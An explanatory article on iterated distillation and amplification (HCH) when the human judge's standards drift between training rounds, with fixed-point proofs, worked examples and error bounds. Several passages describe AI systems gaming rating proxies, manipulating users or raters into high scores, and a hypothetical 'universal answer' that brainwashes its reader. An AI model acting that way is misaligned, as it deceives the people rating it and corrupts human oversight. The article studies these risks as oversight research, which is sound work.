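# Iterated distillation when the human judge changes between rounds

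## How iterated distillation copies a human's judgement

Iterated distillation is a proposed way to train an AI system on tasks that no person can perform or check alone. A person answers questions with help from the current version of the system. A new version then learns to give those answers without the person, and the person repeats the process with the new version as the helper. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed the idea in the 2010s. It is also called iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). It is a form of scalable oversight, which tries to use AI to extend human judgement. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists it alongside debate between AI systems and the use of AI critics to look for flaws in a model's work.

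The mathematics of iterated distillation is worked out as if the person's judgement were fixed, but a real person who answers questions for weeks learns the subject, gets tired, and picks up habits from the answers on the screen.

### Tasks that nobody can mark

A machine learning system improves by using a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can work out who won a game of Go, and a person can correctly label a photograph. Neither source works for designing a city's transit system. A person cannot take in enough of the problem to say reliably which of two designs is better, and waiting to see how the finished system performs delays new data by ten years. Christiano and colleagues call such tasks "beyond human scale".

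A system could instead be trained on something easy to measure that usually goes along with what people want, such as users' reported satisfaction. But a system trained hard on this measure may learn to make its results look better than they are, or to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Iterated distillation assumes that someone who cannot do a whole task may still see how to divide it, and can do the very small pieces. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a large computer network. No one can manage every detail of that job, but a person can split it into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways the two might interact. The smallest pieces are ones a person can do directly, such as judging whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious.

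### One round, step by step

The judge, H, is a person, and M_n is the model after n rounds. A round begins when the judge receives a question and asks M_n a subquestion whose answer would help. The judge reads M_n's answer before asking the next subquestion, and after a set number of them writes an answer to the original question. This process is called amplification, and the combined system of the judge and the copies of the model is written Amplify^H(M_n).

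Those who run the process collect many such questions with their final answers. They then train a new model to go straight from question to final answer, with no judge and no subquestions. This is distillation. In symbols:

M_(n+1) ≈ Amplify^H(M_n)

The sign is ≈ because training never copies perfectly.

At the start M_0 answers at random, so the judge ignores it, and M_1 learns the answers the judge can give unaided. M_2 learns the answers of a judge who can delegate parts of the work to M_1, and each later round adds another layer of delegation. If the copying were perfect and the judge always asked three subquestions, M_3 would reproduce the joint work of 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 judges, and M_10 that of 29,524. Christiano and colleagues accordingly describe the hoped-for result as an approximation to "an exponentially large team of copies of H". This comparison describes only the model's answers,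 because the model trains on questions and finished answers and may reach those answers by a method quite unlike the judge's.

The scheme most closely resembles AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Ajeya Cotra uses to introduce it in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. AlphaGo Zero has a network that predicts good moves and a search through possible continuations that improves on those predictions. The network is trained to predict the moves the search chooses, and the next search uses the improved network. The search corresponds to amplification. Its algorithm stays the same throughout training, whereas amplification in Cotra's account is an interactive process that a human directs.

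Go also differs from iterated distillation in having rules that determine who won. Christiano and colleagues stress that iterated distillation has no outside measure of a good answer, and that the only standard is the one implicit in how the judge combines the subanswers. If a Go program's search got worse halfway through training, its results would show it, but if the judge's standard changed, the measure of a good answer would change with it.

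Similar loops now use an AI as the judge. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model critiques a stronger model's answers, and the stronger model can use the critique to revise them. Training then teaches the stronger model to do as well without the critique, and the cycle repeats several times. An engineer can save an exact copy of such a critic and restore it unchanged at any time, which is impossible with a human judge.

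### A question split over three levels

In Christiano and colleagues' transit example, the top-level question is which of two designs is better. To answer it, the judge might ask which is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each.

To answer the question about usefulness, a judge would want to know, among other things, how many people each system could carry and how many would use it. To forecast use, the judge would ask how many people ride now, whether the counts contain errors, and where the trend is heading. These questions are small enough that a person with the figures could make a fair attempt at them.

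The answers then go back up the tree, and at each level somebody has to decide what they imply together. Much of that is a matter of fact, but some of it requires value judgements, such as how much extra waiting is acceptable in exchange for a cheaper line, or how heavily to count costs that fall thirty years from now. Christiano and colleagues intend the model to learn these value judgements along with the skill, so the judge's values affect the answers at every level, not only at the top.

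In each round of training, the judge splits a question once and the current model answers the parts directly, so no one builds the whole tree. The lower levels affect the answers only through what the model learned in earlier rounds.

In 2016 Christiano described the ideal that lies behind this, and called it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Imagine a person with a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as that same person would, if the person had that same machine. Unfold the definition and the result is a tree of people who consult copies of themselves, who consult further copies, with no set depth. In symbols:

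HCH = Amplify^H(HCH)

HCH is a fixed point of the amplification step, meaning that one more perfect round would leave it unchanged. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, points out that training would reach HCH only with unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited time. The definition picks out a single model only if every chain of subquestions ends in something the person can answer without help. People still assess the scheme against HCH. Hubinger says that whether HCH is a good standard will probably depend heavily on which humans take part and how they answer.

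### Writing answers or approving them

Instead of writing answers for the model to imitate, the judge can rate what the model proposes. The model suggests an action, such as an email to a client, and the judge rates it, again with the current model's help. Training then pushes the model towards actions that would earn high ratings. Hubinger treats this design, approval-based amplification, separately from imitative amplification. A reader who commented on *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* described the judge as a passive template in the imitative design and an active rater in the approval-based one.

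The choice matters for safety, because training for high ratings favours whatever sways the rater. It makes no difference to the problem of a changing judge, because what the model learns is a function of H under either method. Suppose the judge would rate a certain email 8 out of 10 in March and 5 in June. A model trained on the June ratings learns to avoid that email. Similarly, if the judge had begun to write differently by June, a model trained to imitate the judge would learn to write a different email.

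### The same letter in every round

Cotra's pseudocode for the scheme takes H as input once, then repeatedly amplifies and distils. Each pass replaces the model but keeps the same H. Stuart Armstrong's critique, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, describes the step in the same way, with each new model made from H and the previous model. HCH goes further by using the same H at every node of the tree.

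One of Cotra's readers took this for a slip and suggested code in which something else takes over as overseer after the first round. Another replied that "H is always the same", because an ordinary human trains every new model. The reply is correct about the design, but it also shows how easily two meanings of H can be confused. H can mean a person, and the same person may well work in both round 1 and round 30. In the equations, though, H has to mean a rule that determines the response to a given question and its subanswers. The same person's rule can change between rounds, and HCH describes what the rounds are heading for only if the rule stays the same.

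Christiano and colleagues allowed for one kind of change, in the material the judge reads. They train a second model to predict the judge's moves, so that the judge is needed less often. They note that this predictor needs continual updating, because the model's subanswers keep changing and so the judge keeps seeing new material. This leaves open whether the judge would still respond in the same way to the old material. Their 2018 experiments could not test this, because a hard-coded algorithm stood in for the human.

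*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds the same assumption across methods that train on human feedback, all of which suppose that a rating measures something stable. Formal work on debate depends on the human even more. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), such work describes a task as a computation that occasionally queries a human for a judgement, and that judgement defines what is correct. If the human would judge differently next month, it is hard to say what "correct" refers to.

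### Three ways a judge changes

People judge differently as they learn. A house buyer might admire the fresh paint at the first viewing but check for damp by the tenth, having learned what to look for. The same may happen to people who watch an AI system improve. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) suggests that people who coach a game-playing agent reward it for trying at first but later expect results, so they end up criticising behaviour they once praised.

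Judges also tire. A teacher with sixty essays to mark reads the first ten closely, but skims the last ten and gives them middling grades. The teacher can read closely again after a night's sleep, whereas the buyer doesn't so easily forget what they learned about damp.

The models' answers also affect the judge. An editor who spends the day on machine-written drafts may come to hear their smooth phrasing as normal and mark plainer prose as unfinished. Unlike the other changes, the training process causes this one. Armstrong argues that a judge who relies on very capable models to summarise evidence and predict consequences can end up endorsing whatever the phrasing of the summaries suggests. This can happen if the models share a bias, even if they don't lie or conspire. He suspects that every way of summarising changes the reader's preferences to some extent. His argument is a thought experiment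 and doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

There is some evidence that people's judgements of unchanged things shift over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves, and their ratings of one human-written idea, identical both times, rose by 0.44 points. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, judged unchanged models steadily more harshly from 2023 to 2024. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), experts scored some proposals again after about three months and gave the same score only 37.5% of the time. However, the scores that changed moved by a single point, some up and some down, which could be ordinary inconsistency with little or no drift (systematic change in one direction).

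The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift" as a common data error and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. This is sensible for labelling a photograph of a cat, because the correct label doesn't depend on the annotator. In iterated distillation, the judge's response is the correct label, so we have to specify which version of the judge counts before we can call a change an error.

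### Two movements in one target

Even with a perfectly constant judge, the answers that the model learns to copy change from round to round. They are supposed to. A better model gives the judge better subanswers, the judge's final answers improve, and the next model has something better to imitate. Christiano and colleagues say that the model "chases this moving target". If the judge changes too, the target moves for a second reason, and the equation needs a number on the H:

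M_(n+1) ≈ Amplify^(H_n)(M_n)

Where answers are numbers, a little algebra separates the two movements. (The split comes from none of the works named above.) Suppose the question is how good a transit design is, on a scale from 0 to 100. Last round the judge, with last round's model, said 60. This round the judge, with the new model, says 75. Now give today's judge last round's model and ask again. If the answer is 64, then 4 of the 15 points come from the change in the judge and the other 11 from the better model:

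75 − 60 = (75 − 64) + (64 − 60)

The reverse experiment would give last round's judge the new model. The split might come out differently, because a judge who has learned something may also make better use of good subanswers. But this experiment can't be run, because a judge, unlike a saved model, can't be restored to an earlier state. The training data contains only the 60 and the 75.

With a constant judge, the second bracket is always zero. The first also becomes zero once further rounds stop changing the model, so the target stops moving. A changing judge can keep the target moving even after the model has nothing left to gain from another round. The two movements aren't independent, because the judge spends the day reading the better model's answers.

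## Stating which human is the target, and checking that the target exists

The equation that defines HCH has HCH on both sides. Such an equation can have one solution, none or many. For example, x = 10 − x holds only for 5, x = x + 1 holds for no number, and x = x holds for every number. All three cases can arise for HCH even if the judge never changes, so the case of a constant judge has to be settled first.

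### When the subquestions run out

We can treat a model as a table that lists one answer to each question. In a perfect round, the judge answers every question while consulting the old table, and those answers make up the new table. A fixed point is a table that a perfect round leaves unchanged.

A question has depth 0 if the judge answers it without consulting the model. It has depth 1 if the judge consults the model only about questions of depth 0, depth 2 if the judge consults it only about questions of depth 1 or less, and so on. In the transit example, a judge who has the figures can say how many people ride now (depth 0). Forecasting future use has depth 1, judging a design's usefulness has depth 2 and choosing between designs has depth 3. The questions are well-founded if every one of them has a depth. The largest depth is d.

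With well-founded questions and a constant judge, d + 1 perfect rounds produce the same table from any starting model, and that table is the only fixed point. None of the works named here contains the following proof for iterated distillation, though two contain similar ones. In the first round, the judge answers the depth-0 questions without looking at the model, so M_1 has the judge's own answers to them, whatever M_0 contained. In the second round, the judge answers each depth-1 question by asking M_1 only depth-0 questions, whose answers are already settled, so M_2 has settled answers at depths 0 and 1. Each further round settles one more level, so M_(d+1) has settled answers at every depth. The transit example needs four rounds.

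The table just built is the only fixed point. A process started from any fixed point never changes it, but after d + 1 rounds the result must match the table just built, so the two are the same. Because the starting model makes no difference, d + 1 perfect rounds also repair the damage from a botched round.

The same result is known for Boolean networks, which are sets of switches that each reset according to the states of some of the others. Richard (2013), in *Fixed point theorems for Boolean networks expressed in terms of forbidden subnetworks*, credits François Robert with proving in 1980 that if no chain of influence leads from a switch back to itself, the network has exactly one fixed point. Aracena, Cabrera-Crot and Salinas (2020) state in *Finding the fixed points of a Boolean network* that such a network with n switches reaches its fixed point within n updates from any start. If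 each switch stands for a yes/no question, an update is a perfect round. Robert also showed that one pass is enough if the switches reset one at a time in the right order. For distillation, this would mean training on the depth-0 questions first and working upwards.

The proof by Aracena and colleagues suggests a looser requirement. They first collect the switches that always reset to the same value, then those that do so once the first group has settled, and so on. By the same reasoning, a nonsensical subanswer that would lead the judge in a circle does no harm as long as the settled subanswers never do so, because the nonsensical subanswers disappear from the lower levels before the upper levels depend on them.

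Hubinger uses an induction of this kind in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. His judge predicts a computer program's output by working through one step by hand and asking the model what the program will output from there. If the program is about to stop, the judge needs no help. Otherwise the model gets a question one step nearer the end, so the answers are right by induction on the number of steps left. The proof works only for programs that stop.

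A target can exist but take too many rounds to reach. A program with 100 cells of memory, each holding a 0 or a 1, can pass through more than 10^30 states before it stops, and Hubinger's judge would need about one round for each. A reader of his post objected that, on standard assumptions, no physical machine could solve the hardest problems his proof covers, so arguments about the safety of the fixed point don't apply to models that people can build. Another replied that it is still useful to know what a perfectly trained model would do. The objection is strong when the target takes 10^30 rounds to reach, but much weaker when it takes only 3.

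Depth also depends on how the judge splits a question. If a judge adds up 1,024 numbers by setting one aside and asking for the sum of the rest, the chain has depth 1,023. Halving the list each time gives depth 10.

*Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) reposts Christiano's definition of HCH. One reader, Richard Kennaway, asked where the recursion stops, and another, Vaniver, answered that this depends on the judge's strategy. If the judge passes every question on unchanged, the recursion never ends and nobody does any work, but it should end if the judge answers the easy questions and splits the hard ones. Vaniver also suggested sending each subquestion with a record of the questions above it, to catch cycles in which A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. Kennaway concluded that the judge must ask only questions that are "smaller" in some well-ordered sense.

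Whoever runs the process can enforce this with a budget. Each question gets a number, and its subquestions get a lower one. At zero, the judge has to answer alone, even if only to say that the question is too hard. Every question then has a depth, whatever the judge's habits, but some answers at the bottom will be poor.

A small budget still allows a great deal of work. A reader, cousin_it, asked what a tree of people ten levels deep could achieve if each person had one day and ten queries. That tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work but corresponds to only ten perfect rounds. Christiano guessed that the tree could start without calculus and reach general relativity, at least if people in it could pass pointers to longer material. He added that most people were less optimistic.

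### Judges who repeat or contradict the model

If the judge asks the model each question word for word and copies down its answer, the round leaves the model's table of answers unchanged, so every model is a fixed point. With twenty yes/no questions, there are 2^20 (1,048,576) possible tables, and all of them satisfy the definition of HCH. The process starts with M_0's random answers and never changes them.

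Suppose a judge thinks the model is always wrong and writes the opposite of what it answers. If M_0 answers yes, M_1 answers no and M_2 answers yes again. Every round therefore changes any model that gives one definite answer.

Loops can also run through several questions. Suppose the judge decides whether design A is better than design B by asking the model whether B is better than A and reversing its answer, and decides whether B is better than A in the same way. One consistent table of answers favours A and another favours B, and neither depends on the judge's own view of the designs. The process may reach neither table, because if M_0 answers yes to both questions, M_1 answers no to both, M_2 answers yes to both, and so on for ever.

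Richard gives a general rule for such loops, which follows from work by Julio Aracena. Applied to questions, a link is positive if a yes to the subquestion can turn the judge's final answer from no to yes, and negative if it can turn that answer from yes to no. A loop is negative if it contains an odd number of negative links and positive otherwise. The repeating judge creates a positive loop and the contradicting judge a negative one. The two designs form a positive loop because the two reversals cancel out. A network with no positive loops has at most one fixed point, and a network with no negative loops has at least one. The rule covers only definite yes/no answers.

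A team that records which subquestions the judge asks for each question can look for loops in those records. If it finds loops of both kinds, it can't use the rule to determine whether the target exists, and there may be no quick way to find out. Aracena and colleagues cite a proof that deciding whether an arbitrary network has a fixed point is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

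### Random answers guarantee a fixed point, but not a single one

The contradicting judge does have a fixed point if the model may answer at random. Let p be the chance that the model answers yes. The judge reverses the answer, so the next model answers yes with chance 1 − p. At a fixed point these chances are equal, so p = 1/2.

Christiano helped work out the same solution in a different setting. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) studies an imaginary device, the oracle, that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. One such program asks the oracle what the program itself will output, then outputs the opposite. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) finds that either definite reply contradicts itself and concludes that the oracle must give each reply half the time.

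The process may not reach a fixed point even when one exists. Starting from p = 0.9, the contradicting judge produces 0.1, then 0.9, and keeps alternating. Mixing the training data can stop the alternation. If half the answers come from the judge and half from the current model, the next chance of a yes is (1 − p)/2 + p/2 = 1/2, so the process reaches the fixed point in one round. Mixing doesn't move the fixed points, because at a fixed point the judge's answers already have the same distribution as the model's.

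A constant judge always has at least one fixed point if there are finitely many questions and answers, every subquestion belongs to the same set of questions, and there is a fixed limit on how many subquestions the judge asks. Limiting message length guarantees the first two conditions. The judge must also learn about the model only by reading its answers, with a fresh random draw each time.

The proof uses Brouwer's theorem. A model is now a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer to each question. Blending two such lists in any proportion gives another valid list, so the set of all models is a solid shape that has no holes or dents and includes its edges. The chance that the judge gives a particular final answer is a sum over all the ways the consultation could lead to it. Each term is the product of the chances of the subanswers along the way and of the judge's own choices.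 The sum is therefore a polynomial in the model's probabilities, so a small change to the model makes only a small change to the next one. Brouwer's theorem says that a continuous function from such a shape into itself leaves at least one point where it was. For example, if you lay a map of a park on the ground inside the park, some point on the map lies exactly over the place it represents.

Fallenstein and colleagues write out the same kind of polynomial for their oracle. Their oracle's reply jumps from 0 to 1 when a probability crosses a threshold, so for finite sets of queries they instead use the Nash equilibria of a specially built game to prove that the oracle exists. None of these works applies Brouwer's theorem to HCH.

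If messages can be any length, the set of questions is infinite and this argument no longer works. For oracles, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves existence on all queries using an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, a relative of Brouwer's. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) adds that a suitable oracle can be limit computable, meaning that a program can approach the oracle's behaviour through successive guesses, though in general nobody can tell when the guesses are close enough. Both results concern programs, and applying them to a person would take a further argument.

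Brouwer's theorem gives at least one fixed point, but a sensible judge can have several. Suppose the judge asks the model the same yes/no question three times and records the majority answer. If the model answers yes with probability p, the next model answers yes with probability 3p² − 2p³. The fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. A model that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.648, then to about 0.72, and eventually always answers yes, while one that starts at 0.4 eventually always answers no. The result depends on the starting model because the judge applies the same rule in both cases and adds no opinion about the question.

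### The "universal answer"

In a comment on Christiano's post, cousin_it raised a more sinister version of the problem. HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes its reader into returning the same answer, or it might be irrationally convinced of something, such as that God exists but nobody can communicate the proof. The commenter also asked whether an approximation to HCH would lead to the right fixed point.

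Christiano agreed that if the questions aren't well-founded, specifying the judge doesn't specify HCH uniquely, because "there is a class of solutions". He wrote that if one of them is bad, somebody has to rule it out, and that he wouldn't count on a method finding the right one on its own.

The universal answer might spread quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the judge asks three subquestions about every question, that one universal answer among the replies is enough to convert him, and that initially one reply in a thousand, at random, is such an answer. The share is about 0.3% after one round and 52% after six, so a single slip in training could matter a great deal.

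Well-founded questions prevent this even if the judge is completely suggestible. At depth 0 the judge reads nothing from the model, so the universal answer cannot influence the judgment. One perfect round removes it from depth 0, a second removes it from depth 1, and d + 1 rounds remove it from the whole table. Well-founded questions do not protect against cousin_it's other example, because a judge may hold an irrational conviction without the model's influence, and the single fixed point will then contain that conviction.

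Another commenter, Rafael Harth, suggested defining a trainable version of HCH as the limit of infinitely many training steps, starting from a prediction of what the human would answer. If the limit exists, it determines a single solution. But for the majority-vote judge, that is whichever solution lies on the same side of 1/2 as the starting model, and for the contradicting judge, the limit exists only if the process starts at exactly 1/2.

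### Every date has its own HCH

Harth also pointed out that HCH is really a family of schemes, with one member for each choice of human and of thinking time. If the judge changes, the date is a third choice. The judge of round n has this HCH:

HCH_n = Amplify^(H_n)(HCH_n)

Suppose that the cheaper of two transit lines adds six minutes to the average wait. The judge accepts up to five extra minutes in March and up to eight in June. HCH chooses the more expensive line if the March judge is at every node of the tree, and the cheaper line if the June judge is. Even if the questions are well-founded on both dates, so that each judge's equation has exactly one solution, "the fixed point" is undefined until a judge is specified.

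Some changes in the judge do not change HCH. For example, a judge might become much better at spotting absurd forecasts of passenger numbers. If the settled answers never include an absurd forecast, this improvement changes H but not HCH. For well-founded questions, one model can be a fixed point in every round only if every change in the judge leaves HCH the same.

A change in the judge can also affect whether the target is unique. A judge who could estimate a repair bill unaided in March may, by June, be in the habit of asking the model the same question and copying its answer. The question had depth 0 in March and HCH had one answer to it, but in June every answer is a fixed point. A team that checked for loops at the start should check again later.

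### Four possible targets

With a changing judge, "the model has converged to HCH" could refer to any of four targets. (The list is a derivation and comes from none of the works named above.)

- The first judge: HCH_0, built from H_0, the judge as he was in the first round.
- The latest judge: HCH_N, built from H_N, where N is the last round before training stops.
- The settled judge: HCH_∞, built from H_∞, the rule that H_n approaches as the rounds go on, if it approaches one.
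- The judge with a history: HCH_G, built from one function G that takes the judge's history as an input along with the question.

The first judge, H_0, gives a definite target before training starts. The argument above shows that training reaches this target only if H_0 supplies the answers for d + 1 rounds, but the judge may already be H_1 by the second round.

The latest judge is available to say whether a finished answer looks right. However, this target depends on when the team stops. A team that plans 20 rounds and then adds 10 more changes its target, even if nobody mentions it. Reaching HCH_N also requires keeping H_N as the judge for d + 1 rounds.

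The settled judge exists only if, for every question and every set of subanswers, the judge's response stops changing or its probabilities approach a limit. With well-founded questions, a perfect process reaches the target d + 1 rounds after the judge stops changing. No finite record can prove that the judge has stopped, because a judge who hasn't changed for ten rounds may change in the eleventh. A judge who is alert every Monday and tired every Friday never settles. If the model's own answers change the judge, different starting models may lead to different settled judges.

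### Writing the judge as a function of question and history

Let h stand for everything about the judge's past that affects how he answers, such as the cases he has seen, the hours he has worked today and the model answers he has read. Then a single function G can describe him on every date:

H_n(question, subanswers) = G(question, subanswers, h_n)

G doesn't change, because everything that used to change in the judge is now in h_n. The model must also take the history as an input, so its table has a row for each pair of question and history. If the questions are well-founded for every history, the earlier proof applies to these pairs unchanged, so there is exactly one fixed point, and d + 1 perfect rounds that cover all the pairs reach it from any starting point.

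To define the target, we have to choose which history the copies inside the tree have. The simplest rule gives every copy the same history as the judge at the top. HCH_G is then a collection containing the HCH for every possible history, including HCH_0 and HCH_N. Alternatively, each copy could inherit what the judge above it has just read, so the histories would grow longer further down the tree. Both rules give a well-defined target, but the two targets can differ.

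The table is very large even if the record shows only whether the judge has learned to recognise each of 20 kinds of flaw. That makes 2^20 possible histories, so with 10,000 questions the table has more than 10 billion rows. A real judge who learns to spot the flaws one at a time and forgets none of them passes through just 21 of those histories, from knowing no flaws to knowing all 20. Nobody can collect data on the rest from this judge, so the model has to extrapolate how he would have answered if, for example, he had learned about the twelfth flaw before the third. A fuller record makes the data even sparser, because a history that lists every text the judge has read never occurs twice.

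The trained system also needs a judge's history whenever someone uses it. A user who wants to compare two transit designs supplies only the question, so the operators have to supply the history. If they enter h_0, they get the first judge's answer, and if they enter h_N, they get the latest judge's. They could also enter the history of a rested judge who knows all 20 flaws and has never read a model's answer. The system would return an answer for that judge too, although no such person took part in the training.

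## Working out what the model copies when the human changes each round

Suppose the judge changes between rounds for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. Someone who rates transit designs might take an evening course in engineering, or move house and start to depend on the bus. (It is harder to analyse a judge whom the model's own answers change, because the judge and the model then influence each other.) Suppose also, for now, that each new model copies its training answers perfectly. Then M_10 comes from H_9, who consulted M_9, which came from H_8, who consulted M_8, and so on:

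M_10 = Amplify^(H_9)(M_9) = Amplify^(H_9)(Amplify^(H_8)(M_8)) = …

Each level down this tree has an earlier version of the judge, whereas HCH has the same person at every node. When M_10 chooses between two transit designs, it weighs cost against usefulness as H_9 would, but its view of what makes a design useful comes from H_8, its forecasts of future use from H_7, and its reading of today's passenger counts from H_6. In general, M_n's answer to a question of depth k combines the work of k + 1 judges, from H_(n−1) at the top to H_(n−1−k) at the bottom, so the model matches no single person unless those judges happen to agree.

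### One model, two standards

A small example shows the effect. It follows from the definitions and isn't taken from any of the works named here. There are eight items, with qualities from 1 to 8. In round n the judge accepts an item if its quality is at least 2 + 0.5n, so the judge gets stricter by half a point each round. The question is "how many of these are acceptable?" Given a list, the judge splits it in half, asks the model to count the acceptable items in each half, and adds the two counts. Given a single item, the judge decides directly. Getting from eight items to single items takes three halvings.

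M_10 learned to count the passing items in a group of eight from H_9, who added up M_9's counts for groups of four. M_9 learned to count groups of four from H_8, who relied on M_8 to count pairs. M_8 learned to count pairs from H_7, who relied on M_7 to judge single items, and M_7 learned to judge those from H_6. H_6's threshold was 2 + 3 = 5, so items 5, 6, 7 and 8 pass and M_10 answers 4. But if a user shows M_10 the same items one at a time, it applies the threshold it learned from H_9, which is 6.5, and only items 7 and 8 pass.

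| How the user asks M_10 | Judge whose standard applies to the items | Threshold | Items accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight at once | H_6 | 5 | 4 |
| Two lists of four | H_7 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Four pairs | H_8 | 6 | 3 |
| One at a time | H_9 | 6.5 | 2 |

No constant judge who can add would produce this table, whatever the threshold.

H_9 could easily mistake the problem for an inability to add, since M_10 outputs 4 and counting the eight items by hand gives 2. More practice at addition would not help, because M_10 already matches its training answers exactly. For the same reason, a team that compares the model with its training data will find nothing wrong. To find the problem, the team has to ask M_10 the same question both whole and in pieces and compare the answers.

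The gap between the two standards is the change per round times the depth of the question, which here is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points. At depth 10 it would be 5 points. The oldest standards therefore apply to the deepest questions, which people most need the model for and are least able to check.

Holding the judge constant for four rounds removes the mismatch. Suppose the judge keeps the threshold of 6.5 in rounds 9, 10, 11 and 12. M_10 applies it to single items, M_11 to pairs as well, M_12 to lists of four, and M_13 to all eight. The answer for the whole list goes from 4 to 3, stays at 3, and reaches 2 with M_13, which gives the same total however the user asks. Four rounds is d + 1 for questions of depth 3, as in the proof for a constant judge. Shorter rounds also help, because a judge who changes at a steady pace changes less during four day-long rounds than during four month-long ones.

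### How far behind the model can fall

When the questions contain loops, there is no bottom level to count up from, but a bound is still possible if the differences between models shrink in each round.

Let the answers be numbers, and let the distance between two models be the largest difference between their answers to the same question. The contraction factor c is the largest fraction of that distance that can remain after a round with the same judge. If two models are 10 points apart, the judge's final answers using one are at most 10c points from the judge's final answers using the other. Let δ be the largest change in HCH_n from one round to the next, and ε the largest error that distillation adds.

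Now follow one round. M_n starts at some distance e_n from HCH_(n−1), the target that belongs to the judge who trained it. The judge changes, so the distance to the new target, HCH_n, is at most e_n + δ. Amplification with H_n leaves HCH_n where it is and shrinks the distance to at most c(e_n + δ). Distillation then adds up to ε:

e_(n+1) ≤ c(e_n + δ) + ε

Over many rounds the error settles at or below the value that makes the two sides equal:

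e ≤ (cδ + ε)/(1 − c)

With c = 0.8, δ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the bound is 1.3/0.2 = 6.5 points. With a constant judge, δ is 0 and the bound is 2.5 points.

The error can be as large as the bound allows. For example, a judge might rate a design by giving 80% weight to the model's rating and 20% to a personal impression that rises by one point per round. If the model's rating matched the impression, the judge would return the same rating, so the impression is the fixed point. If each distillation comes out half a point too low, a model that starts on target is 1.3 points behind after one round, 5.8 after ten, and eventually 6.5. If the judge then stops changing, the gap shrinks to about 2.9 points after ten more rounds.

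This judge seems to change much less than the target does. When the judge sees the same model rating in two successive rounds, its final answers differ by only 0.2 points. In general, if a judge's answers to the same material shift by at most s per round, HCH can move by as much as s/(1 − c), because the shift recurs at every level of the tree. Here a 0.2-point shift in the judge's answers moves the target by 1 point, which adds 4 points to the model's error. A team that tests its judge on old material and finds a shift of 0.2 points shouldn't assume that the model is off by a similar amount.

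Bernstein and Dall'Anese (2018), in *Asynchronous and Distributed Tracking of Time-Varying Fixed Points*, prove nearly the same bound for algorithms that track a moving solution, such as those that manage a network while conditions change. They measure the error after the target has moved once more, which adds δ and gives 7.5 points in the example. That is the right figure when the team trains a model with this month's judge and next month's judge has to use it.

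They also work out what happens when some of the inputs are out of date. In iterated distillation, this would mean the judge consults old copies of the model. If the copies can be up to three rounds old, the bound in the example rises from 7.5 to 19.5 points. The extra term is proportional to how much the target moves, so old copies do no lasting harm when the judge is constant.

### When differences shrink

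The bound is useful only if c is below 1, so when the model's answers shift, the judge's answers must shift by less. This is a fair assumption when the judge has evidence of their own. If a judge averages four of the model's ratings, each 10 points too high, with one accurate rating of their own, the average is 8 points too high, so c = 0.8.

A judge who copies the model's answer word for word has c = 1, as does a judge who always writes the opposite. If the judge asks three times and records the majority answer, c is above 1. Two models that say yes with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 become models with probabilities of about 0.35 and 0.65, so the difference between them grows. Sharp cut-offs also break the assumption. If a judge rejects every line that costs more than £500 million, forecasts of £499 million and £501 million lead to opposite verdicts.

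The counting example also breaks the condition that c be below 1. If the model's count for each half is one too high, the total is two too high, so c = 2. The process still settled because an error could double only three times before it reached the top question. When questions are well-founded, the process can therefore settle even if c is not below 1, although errors at the bottom can be much larger by the time they reach the top. With loops, an error can keep growing without this limit.

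In optimisation, researchers can often prove that differences shrink. The standard case in *Tracking solutions of time-varying variational inequalities* (2024) is gradient descent on a smooth, bowl-shaped function, where every step cuts the distance to the lowest point by a fixed proportion. For a person, c has to be estimated. A team could raise all the model's subanswers by 10 points on some questions and measure how far the judge's final answers move. An average over many questions would underestimate c, because c is defined by the question on which the judge depends most on the model.

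### Following a judge who is also inconsistent

The bound allows for the error ε to go in the same direction every time. But much of a judge's inconsistency is random, and averaging reduces it. One way to average is to train each model on a mixture in which a share η of the answers comes from the amplified judge and the rest from the current model. A small η reduces the effect of the judge's good and bad days but makes the model slow to follow real changes.

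Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, calculates how to balance the two for a judge whose final answer is a weighted sum of the model's answers plus a constant. For a model that starts on target, the share that minimises a simple bound on the total squared error is

η = (2W / ((1 − c)τσ²T))^(1/3)

where T is the number of rounds, W is the sum of the squared movements of the target and σ² is the size of the random error. The factor τ is 1 if errors in different rounds are unrelated and larger if they persist. With c = 0.8, σ = 2 and τ = 1, a target that moves 0.1 points per round calls for a share of about 0.29, and one that moves 0.3 points calls for about 0.61. If half of each round's error carries over to the next, as it might for a judge who sleeps badly all week, τ is 3 and the 0.29 falls to 0.20.

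Because W adds up squared changes, a sudden change increases it more than a gradual one of the same total size. A ten-point change in a single round adds 100 to W, while the same change spread evenly over ten rounds adds 10. Khodadadian also proves that, within a certain range of W, no method can beat this one by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even a method that can see future answers.

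To use the formula, a team must know the noise and the movement in advance. Khodadadian avoids this requirement by running several versions with different shares and comparing them with extra observations of the target that are right on average. When the target is HCH, a judge can provide such observations only for questions simple enough to answer without the model, and those questions have the least lag.

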